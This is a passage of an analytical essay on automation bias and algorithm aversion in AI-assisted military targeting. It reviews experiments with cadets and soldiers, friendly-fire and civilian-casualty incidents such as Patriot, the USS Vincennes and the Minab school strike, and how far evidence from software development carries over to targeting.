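In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, all future army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To recruit the cadets, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets taking it and offered a tiny amount of course credit. Of those, 45% completed the survey.

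The main comparison covers only the easier rounds in which the AI gave advice. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not always check the recommendation.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
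| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the rounds in the first row, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in exactly half, civilians switched in 143 of the 796 rounds with wrong advice (18%) and cadets in 20 of 258 (8%).

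Kahn and colleagues get almost the same result from a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice. This statistical model estimates the difference between the groups while adjusting for their other differences, such as age, sex and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians and 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Even these rates leave out people whose first answer was wrong and who kept it when the AI gave the same answer. Leaving them out makes sense for counting mistakes that the AI caused. But at a headquarters, AI advice that matches an officer's mistake could discourage anyone from rechecking it.

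### The 45% who did not switch

Kahn and colleagues classify every failure to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The data do not support this conclusion. They classify 45% of all rounds as aversion, but only about half of the advice was correct, so this is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. In most of these rounds, people must have already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch.

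If cadets' first answers in these rounds were as accurate as their answers in practice, they would have started with the wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. That assumption is only a guess, because the test rounds had a time limit. Cadets switched answers in about 29 rounds, so they would have followed correct advice about half the time when it contradicted their first answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

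The same counts give a rough idea of whether the advice helped. If exactly half of it was correct, civilians switched to the right answer about 78 times and to the wrong answer 143 times, while cadets switched to the right answer about 29 times and to the wrong one 20 times. The advice clearly hurt the civilians. It may have helped the cadets slightly, but their numbers are small, and the result could easily reverse if the true split between right and wrong advice wasn't even.

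The AI in this experiment was no more accurate than chance, but participants did not know this. A cadet who could identify 77% of the aircraft would have done best to ignore it. Algorithm aversion usually means rejecting a machine that is at least as good as the alternative, so rejecting this AI's advice does not qualify.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, but it made little difference whether they were told it was an AI or a human. Civilians in the comparison group hardly responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible, given what the cadets knew, to pay more attention to the tested adviser. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one. If a supplier's claims about testing also don't reflect better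 accuracy, an officer who responds sensibly to them may accept more mistakes.

### Understanding the task

The cadets may have had a lower error rate because they were better at identifying aircraft. Participants had only two possible answers, so the civilians' average practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing. Many civilians may not have known which features to look for, or may not have tried very hard. It may be reasonable for someone who is guessing to prefer the answer of a system that has supposedly been tested.

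This would fit findings in coding, where people who understand a program less well take longer to find its faults, but the regression does not directly support it. Practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, and cadets had about 60% lower odds of doing so even after adjustment for those scores.

That is weaker evidence against the explanation than it appears, because five practice rounds are too few to measure a person's ability well. If every civilian had guessed, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 25, so most of the differences between civilians' scores were probably luck.

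The way the researchers counted errors can also hide the benefit of expertise. Only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one, so people who were better at the task had more chances to make this error. Suppose an expert and a guesser each receive wrong advice 100 times. The expert starts with the right answer 90 times and abandons it in 10% of those cases. The guesser starts with the right answer 50 times and abandons it in 18% of those cases. Each makes nine errors, so the count shows no benefit from expertise, even though the expert was better at resisting wrong advice.

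For the same reason, the comparison may understate the cadets' advantage. They probably started with more right answers than the civilians did, but lost fewer of them.

Background in AI did not predict errors in this regression either. This is compatible with the curve in the larger study, because the regression tested for a steady rise or fall and could miss an effect that rises and then levels off. Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits but more doubtful about its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

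West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were training for a profession in which misidentifying an aircraft can cause deaths, while the civilians were answering a survey in nine countries.

The two groups also took the test three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. This may explain some of the difference between them, because whether people follow wrong advice depends partly on what they expect from an AI, and by 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing should not matter much, since recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology, but this applies only to identifying the aircraft,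 not to following the AI's advice. Only a new civilian sample could settle how much of the difference is due to timing.

The experiment also could not detect omission errors, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. In the rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice made anyone less careful.

### Strikes on a replica targeting system

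*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested decisions closer to those that targeting officers make. The researchers built a detailed replica of a real military decision-support system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

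*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. In the example of the truck beside the farmhouse, an officer would be less willing to attack if software had identified it as a rocket launcher than if a colleague had.

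This evidence is important because legal and ethical scholars often assume that officers will defer to a machine, and Shereshevsky points out that these scholars rarely have data to support this. The result also counts against the idea that people use machines to escape blame, since officers who wanted to shift responsibility for dead civilians onto a computer would probably approve more of its most harmful recommendations.

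But officers can trust a machine less than a colleague and still over-accept advice from both. Suppose they review 100 strikes recommended by colleagues and 100 recommended by a machine, and 10 in each set are wrong. They approve 85 of the colleagues' recommendations, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and 70 of the machine's, including 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

Shereshevsky writes that the study found "no evidence of automation bias". This follows if automation bias means deferring to a machine more than to a person, which is how University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* presents the question behind the project. But the term can also mean giving a machine more weight than its accuracy warrants, and the study doesn't rule that out. To test for it, the researchers would need to know how accurate the machine was, and preferably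 to include some wrong recommendations. Shereshevsky reports findings on how willing people were to approve strikes, and does not mention any wrong recommendations.

It is also unclear whether the participants were right to be more sceptical of the machine. If the DSS was as accurate as the intelligence officers, rejecting more of its recommendations was algorithm aversion. If it was less accurate, or the participants had good reason to think so, some extra caution was appropriate, especially when many civilians might die.

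Algorithm aversion does not always save civilians. In the Israeli experiments it meant fewer strikes, because the machine's information supported striking. Kahn and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

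### More detail about the recommendation

When the Israeli researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap between human and machine recommendations disappeared. According to the abstract, this "explainable AI", which shows users what a recommendation is based on, led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader who summarized the study in the comments on Schneier on Security wrote that the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data.

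This could be good or bad. Suppose the system identifies a truck as a rocket launcher and shows its outline, an intercepted radio signal and a record of its movements. One officer might notice that the truck stops at a dairy every morning and reject the recommendation. Another might be reassured by the amount of evidence and approve the strike without reading it. If most people behave like the second officer, explanations will make them trust the machine more without helping them catch its mistakes.

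A rise in approvals alone doesn't show which of these possibilities is correct. To find out, researchers would have to plant recommendations whose supporting details expose a mistake, and see whether people reject more of those while approving more of the sound ones. There is therefore better evidence that explanations reduce aversion than that they reduce over-acceptance.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI. An explanation that the system selects from its own data may also be accurate but leave out a report that would have changed the officer's mind.

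According to the reader's summary, approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy. If so, the decisions partly reflect how participants felt about striking. Someone who wants to attack may accept a recommendation to strike from any source, so their approval would tell us little about their trust in AI. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations and says its findings call for caution.

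### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did test people with wrong information. Eighty-one trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person appeared. They could click the mouse to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

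The unknown person was a threat in some clips and carried a camera or phone instead of a weapon in others. The researchers added labels to some clips, imitating software that recognises objects and draws boxes around them. Some labels were correct and others were wrong, so the researchers could compare decisions in otherwise identical scenes.

The labels, whether correct or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made mistakes. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied mainly on what they could see for themselves.

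The clips often misled participants. In one set, a person came out of a cabin and approached a friendly soldier. The researchers' estimates for the sharper version of these clips imply that participants made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. Most participants who saw the camera version apparently shot someone who was not a threat. Correct labels could have prevented many such mistakes, but they had no detectable effect.

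This looks like the opposite of over-acceptance, and it may have been just as dangerous for the person with the camera. One likely reason is that the researchers had told participants the labels could be inaccurate. The warning may have led them to ignore the labels entirely, when it would have been better to treat them as a reason to look again.

The study was also too small to exclude a moderate effect, so "no significant difference" does not mean that labels never matter. In the same clips, the estimate is uncertain enough that correct labels could have raised a 50% chance of a right decision to about 60%, or lowered it to about 40%.

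The trainees could compare each label with the object on the screen, which resembles checking one of Maven's yellow boxes. Reviewing a name from Lavender is much less similar, because a reviewer cannot see whether a score of 83 is correct and needs other intelligence to judge it. People who confidently overrule a label may have no comparable basis for overruling a score.

### What a short experiment leaves out

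The cadets judged ten aircraft, and the median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. The Australian clips lasted about four minutes in total. Both times are shorter than the roughly 20 minutes it took for people in a 1993 flight simulation to get worse at noticing an automatic system's misses. In Anthropic's permission experiment, the catch rate had fallen sharply after 50 or more prompts, and an experiment with ten or twelve decisions ends well before then.

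The AI that advised the cadets was also wrong unusually often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a system get hundreds of targets right has more reason to stop checking than someone who has just encountered it in a survey.

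Researchers have a practical reason to include so many AI mistakes. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of the cadets' 516 easier rounds, the cadets would have received wrong advice about 26 times. At the estimated rate of 8.3%, they would have followed it about twice, which is too few errors to learn from. An experiment with realistically rare mistakes would need many more participants or much longer sessions.

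These participants also weren't tired from a twelve-hour shift or a month of bad sleep, and they didn't have to find one relevant report among hundreds. RUSI describes near-constant surveillance of Gaza that produces huge amounts of electronic and communications intelligence, while a participant in an experiment receives a short, prepared scenario.

People might be more careful in real targeting than in an experiment, because a real strike can kill people and an officer may have to answer for it. But participants who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than usual, especially when deciding whether to kill civilians. The sizes of these effects are unknown, but the long shifts, mostly correct advice and thousands of repetitions of real targeting seem more likely to increase over-acceptance than to reduce it.

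The number of suggestions matters even if reviewers remain sceptical. Shereshevsky gives an example in which a human-led process identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. His main concern is that armies will cause far more destruction while striking only lawful targets, but more suggestions can also lead to more wrong approvals. Suppose 10% of suggestions are wrong in both processes, and reviewers accept 80% of the wrong human suggestions but only 40% of the wrong machine ones. They would approve 8 wrong targets a year from the human process and 730 from the machine, about 90 times as many, even though algorithm aversion had halved the rate of over-acceptance.

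Orders may matter more than any of this, because a reviewer's private scepticism may make little difference if the procedure is to accept. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of the system reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The unnamed sources who described 20-second checks gave a different account of the timing, but they too said the army had given officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists.

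None of the experiments put participants under a commander who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could study the effect of procedures on teams in a laboratory. For example, researchers could give every team the same faulty system, tell some teams to treat its output as reliable and others to confirm each target independently, and compare how many wrong targets each group approves.

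## What scrutiny follows when a strike goes wrong?

Officers who approve targets often learn little about whether they were right. After a strike, staff routinely check whether the weapon worked as intended, but they may check whether the target was the right one only if someone reports civilian deaths. In the best-known mistakes, existing checks failed. The armed forces then changed their training, software or procedures, usually after people had died.

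### From the strike to the investigation

If a missile destroys the truck beside the farmhouse, staff then carry out a battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the attack achieved. US doctrine divides it into three phases. Staff first use video, satellite images or pilots' reports to work out what the missile hit and how much damage it did. They then judge whether the target can still function, and finally how much the attack has weakened the wider enemy force. They also look for harm to nearby civilians and property, and may recommend a second attack.

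If the truck belonged to a dairy, the mistake could pass through all of this unnoticed, because the missile hit the truck, the truck no longer works, and the enemy appears to have one fewer launcher.

A civilian-harm review usually begins with an allegation, which may come from a soldier, a journalist, an aid group or a survivor. Under a policy the Pentagon adopted in 2023, staff compare the allegation with records of US operations, gather other evidence and decide whether the operation more likely than not harmed civilians. A commander can also order a formal investigation into the causes, but a mistake can go unnoticed at any stage.

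| Stage | What staff ask | How a wrong target can go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Damage assessment | Did the attack have the intended effect? | A precise hit on the wrong target looks like a success |
| Allegation | Has anyone reported civilian harm? | Survivors may not know how to report it, or may be afraid to |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Did a US operation probably cause the harm? | Aerial video may not show who was inside a building |
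| Investigation | What caused the harm? | Investigators may check whether staff followed the rules, but not whether the rules were good enough |

A strike near El Buur in Somalia on 1 April 2018 shows how slow and limited this feedback can be. According to The Intercept (2019), US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that the command's investigation found that personnel had followed standard procedures. No public evidence ties this strike to AI, but an officer who had relied on a machine could have been cleared in the same way and seen no reason to work differently.

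Many allegations do not get that far. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which Africa Command tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in Somalia in the first half of 2019. The command did not acknowledge harming any civilians there that year. Some allegations may have been false, but an officer who saw only the official figures would have had no reason to doubt the targeting process.

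Official reviews do sometimes acknowledge large death tolls. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) described a Pentagon report to Congress on allegations of civilian harm, which acknowledged that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, had already documented the bombing campaign strike by strike. The acknowledgement came more than a year after the attacks, and by then some of the officers involved had probably moved to other posts.

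### The Patriot shootings

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery fired at a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's operators thought it was heading towards them.

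Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded query, had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment, so the crew had limited access to other units' information.

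The crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. According to the inquiry, if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

This was a commission error, because the crew acted on a wrong machine classification, but it is a less clear case of automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues use Patriot as an example of an organisation's bias towards its system, and the training fits that description. But this crew had little evidence against the computer, and the transponder's silence seemed to confirm that the Tornado was hostile. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

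On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Between the first shooting and this one, an American F-16 pilot had fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, but no one was killed. The first shooting had therefore not led to changes fast or thorough enough to prevent the second.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles.

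Even a rare mistake matters under these conditions. Suppose a system recognises all nine missiles but mistakes one in 10,000 friendly sorties for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so roughly 30% of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned to trust the system could not discover this from a test against missiles alone.

The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support them. It also called for better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between units. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootings, later argued that the army had not changed its training enough. Telling operators to intervene more often will not help much unless they have learned to recognise when the machine is wrong.

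### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it launched its missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship, and one operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had probably picked up that code from a military aircraft at the airport, which civilian and military planes shared.

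According to the inquiry, Aegis supplied a height and a transponder code, which people had to interpret and report aloud. The captain acted mostly on those spoken reports, several of which were wrong. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless treat the case as a bias against automation, which makes it sound as though Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew had disagreed.

The crew therefore acted against correct data from their own system, but they did not necessarily distrust it, and some of them seem to have believed that the data supported their actions. The inquiry concluded that stress and a fixation on the expected attack may have led them to distort what they saw. Algorithm aversion is a poor label for this, because people have to know what a machine recommends before they can reject it.

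The recordings greatly affected what the public learned. The Pentagon had first said the aircraft was descending and outside its air corridor, but the inquiry corrected both claims. The Pentagon published a version of the report less than seven weeks after the shooting. The inquiry recommended improving how Aegis displayed altitude, and the navy began a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress.

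The Patriot and Vincennes incidents make it hard to give reviewers a simple instruction about trust. Trusting the system would have helped the Vincennes crew only if they had read it correctly, while the Patriot crew's trust in their system contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The Patriot and Vincennes crews both needed a quick way to check one source of information against another.

### The school in Minab

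On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media had counted 182 dead, 168 of them children. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

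The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had stood inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. American databases still listed it as a military site, so it was not a random building that a computer had mistaken for a barracks.

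US military investigators concluded early on that the United States had carried out the strike, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The most detailed account of the target data comes from officials who spoke to American media in September. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report relaying this coverage, describes commercial satellite images from 2018 showing brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports that one analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets.

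Someone had therefore caught the mistake seven years before the strike, but the correction did not reach the people who needed it. In 1999, a telephone call about the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had similarly failed to reach anyone.

### AI's part in Minab

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the early rush to blame AI was wrong. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role, citing the pending investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

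According to the September reports, however, Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with faulty intelligence and outdated images. According to the officials, some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

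If the officials are right, some of the staff made an omission error and relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was not meant to perform. People had entered the false information into the database, but trust in the software may have given staff less reason to recheck it.

It is less certain whether Maven also made a wrong recommendation. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, while Pentagon officials say Maven does not select targets independently. Both could be true if Maven recommended a site that the database already listed as military and a person then approved it. In that case there would also have been a commission error, but the wrong recommendation would have come from a human mistake in the database rather than from the software.

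The public accounts do not establish who reviewed the target, how long they spent on it or whether they opened a recent image. They also do not show whether the language model connected to Maven was involved. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but that person could have reviewed the target carefully or approved it with a quick click. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors after journalists documented destroyed civilian facilities, but the destruction alone cannot show why someone approved an attack.

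Oliverio reported that witnesses at the congressional hearing on 16 September doubted that human approval is a sufficient safeguard. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. It lists nobody from Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office or Palantir, whose staff are best placed to explain what happened to the target before the strike.

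Central Command has since tightened its reviews. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform. Maven can now reassess underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

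These changes address the reported failure directly. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases itself, and better warnings may lead officers to assume that a target without one is safe to strike. If Maven flags nine of every ten stale entries, officers may check the tenth less carefully than they did before. Exercises with planted outdated entries could test this.

The investigation's findings were still unpublished on 23 October, almost eight months after the strike. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By mid-October, the Pentagon planned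 to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

### Earlier checks that failed

People made checks before each of these disasters, but the checks failed. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's transponder but got no reply. The Vincennes sent radio warnings, but its crew misread data. An analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed, but the note was in the wrong system.

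The reliability of the checks received too little scrutiny before the deaths. The army could have asked how often Patriot would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile in crowded skies. Central Command could have sampled its list of planned targets and compared each entry with a recent image. Either exercise would have taken little effort compared with the harm the mistake caused, and neither required knowing in advance which aircraft or building would be the problem.

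This evidence has a strong selection effect. If another analyst's note did reach a targeting officer in 2026 and saved a different school, the public would probably never hear of it. Three disasters can show how checks fail, but not what share of mistakes the checks catch. The time people had also varied, from a minute for the Patriot crew to the years the military had to update its entry for Minab.

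### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

Comparing many strikes is one way around the secrecy about individual ones. In November 2026, Shabibi published an analysis for Airwars of Maven's introduction to Somalia. According to the reporter Katrina Manson, the military began using Maven's computer vision at an airbase there in December 2017, with models trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

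The analysis compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
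| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. AI may have contributed to the increase in strikes by helping the military find more targets, even if each strike was no less accurate.

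The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. The share rose from about 9 of 64 strikes to a little over 30 of 153. If strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules could explain both the additional strikes and the higher death rate. They took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. The new rules might have increased deaths even if Maven prevented some.

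*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article in The Intercept, acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. It says that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified. The figures are consistent with the article's narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The headline is accurate about the order of events but invites readers to infer that AI caused the rise.

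In February 2020, just after the period Airwars analysed, Africa Command maintained that its attacks in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, the woman and child at El Buur. Airwars counted at least 104 deaths in the four years in the table. It relies heavily on public reports, some of which may be wrong, but even if half of its minimum count were mistaken, the official figure would still be 50 too low.

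The Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been involved in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. If that is correct, even investigators with access to secret files may be unable to compare strikes with and without AI. Listing the software used and its recommendations in each strike record would make the comparison possible.

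### The capacity to test and review

The Pentagon has cut the staff who could answer some of these questions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that independently tests major weapons and other systems to shrink from 94 people to 46. He said this would remove duplication and save money. The cut left fewer people whose job was to challenge a programme's own results, although other parts of the armed forces also test AI.

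Experts cited by the Royal Australian Air Force warn that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, testing infrastructure and evaluation processes to independently verify rapidly changing AI systems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy think tank, has warned that rapidly deploying untested AI could cause excessive civilian harm, Wilkins reports in *The Military’s AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. These concerns are more pressing because Maven has undergone dozens of changes since Minab, so testing the February version would reveal little about how the current one behaves.

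Civilian-harm review has also come under pressure. The Pentagon created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian deaths, and Congress wrote it into law. In March 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon intended to close the centre and a related policy office. The later report to Congress shows that some official review continued, but the report dealt with allegations, so it would not have included a wrong strike that nobody reported.

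## Does the pattern seen in coding carry over to targeting?

Some of the reasons developers accept wrong code probably apply to officers who review targets, but we can't infer much about an officer's error rate from a developer's. Officers usually have fewer ways to find out that a suggestion was wrong. They may also have more colleagues checking the suggestions and stronger reasons to be careful. But doctors and pilots, who also do skilled and dangerous work, often follow wrong machine advice in experiments. If AI greatly increases the number of targets, more civilians could die even if reviewers are as careful as before.

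### The argument by analogy

Nobody in the coding studies reviewed targets, and nobody in the military experiments reviewed code. Anyone who applies the coding evidence to targeting is therefore arguing by analogy, roughly like this:

1. Developers often accept machine output without understanding it, and they miss many of its mistakes.
2. They do so because checking takes time, wrong output looks plausible, many mistakes stay hidden, and a run of good suggestions makes the next check seem unnecessary.
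3. Officers who review AI-recommended targets work under the same conditions.
4. Officers therefore probably miss many wrong recommendations too.

Surveys give fair support to the claim that developers accept code without understanding it, but only a few experiments measure how many mistakes developers miss. The claim that targeting officers work under the same conditions as developers is the most doubtful part of the argument. The table compares the two jobs and gives the likely effect of each difference on over-acceptance in targeting.

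| Feature | How targeting differs from coding | Likely effect on over-acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Nobody can try out a strike | Raises it |
| Visible errors | A wrong strike can look like a success | Raises it |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible once someone is dead | Lowers it |
| Cost of checking | Low for an object on a screen, high for a person's score | Depends on the system |
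| Time | Weeks for some planned targets, minutes or less for moving ones | Depends on the target |
| Training | Compulsory, and under the military's control | Lowers it if it covers the system's mistakes |
| Layers of review | Usually more | Lowers it if reviewers judge independently |
| Deception | An enemy tries to fool the machine and the reviewer | Raises it |
| Who bears the harm | Strangers suffer from wrong approvals, the officer's own side from wrong rejections | Raises it |

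These are judgements, not measurements. Counting the rows on each side would not settle the matter, because one feature could outweigh all the others.

### Tests, hidden errors and second chances

A developer can test the discount fix on an invented customer before any real customer sees it. An officer can only look for more evidence about the truck, because a strike cannot be tried out first, so officers lack one of the best ways to catch a mistake. They also avoid the false reassurance of passing tests, which leads some developers to stop checking. But tests catch many real errors, so officers are probably worse off without them.

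Armed forces can still test a targeting system as a whole, but doing so well is hard. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. Engineers can compare a predicted missile path with the real one, but they often have no reliable record of who was a militant. Probasco and colleagues also worry about language models sold as all-purpose battlefield assistants, because users will try them on tasks for which nobody has tested them.

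A system can fail most of the time without its users noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes software that warned hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge its overall accuracy. Officers who seldom learn who was in a targeted vehicle would find it even harder to notice that their system was unreliable.

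If a check is worthwhile when the expected loss outweighs the effort of checking, unnoticed errors make checking look less worthwhile. Suppose a developer notices one error in five and an officer notices one in 50. If their systems are equally accurate, the error rate would seem a tenth as high to the officer as to the developer. The officer would then have to consider a mistake ten times as harmful to have the same reason to check.

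Most people would regard killing a family as far more than ten times as bad as breaking an online checkout, so a conscientious officer may still check carefully even when errors are hidden. But an officer who thinks the system is never wrong has no reason to check, however bad an error would be.

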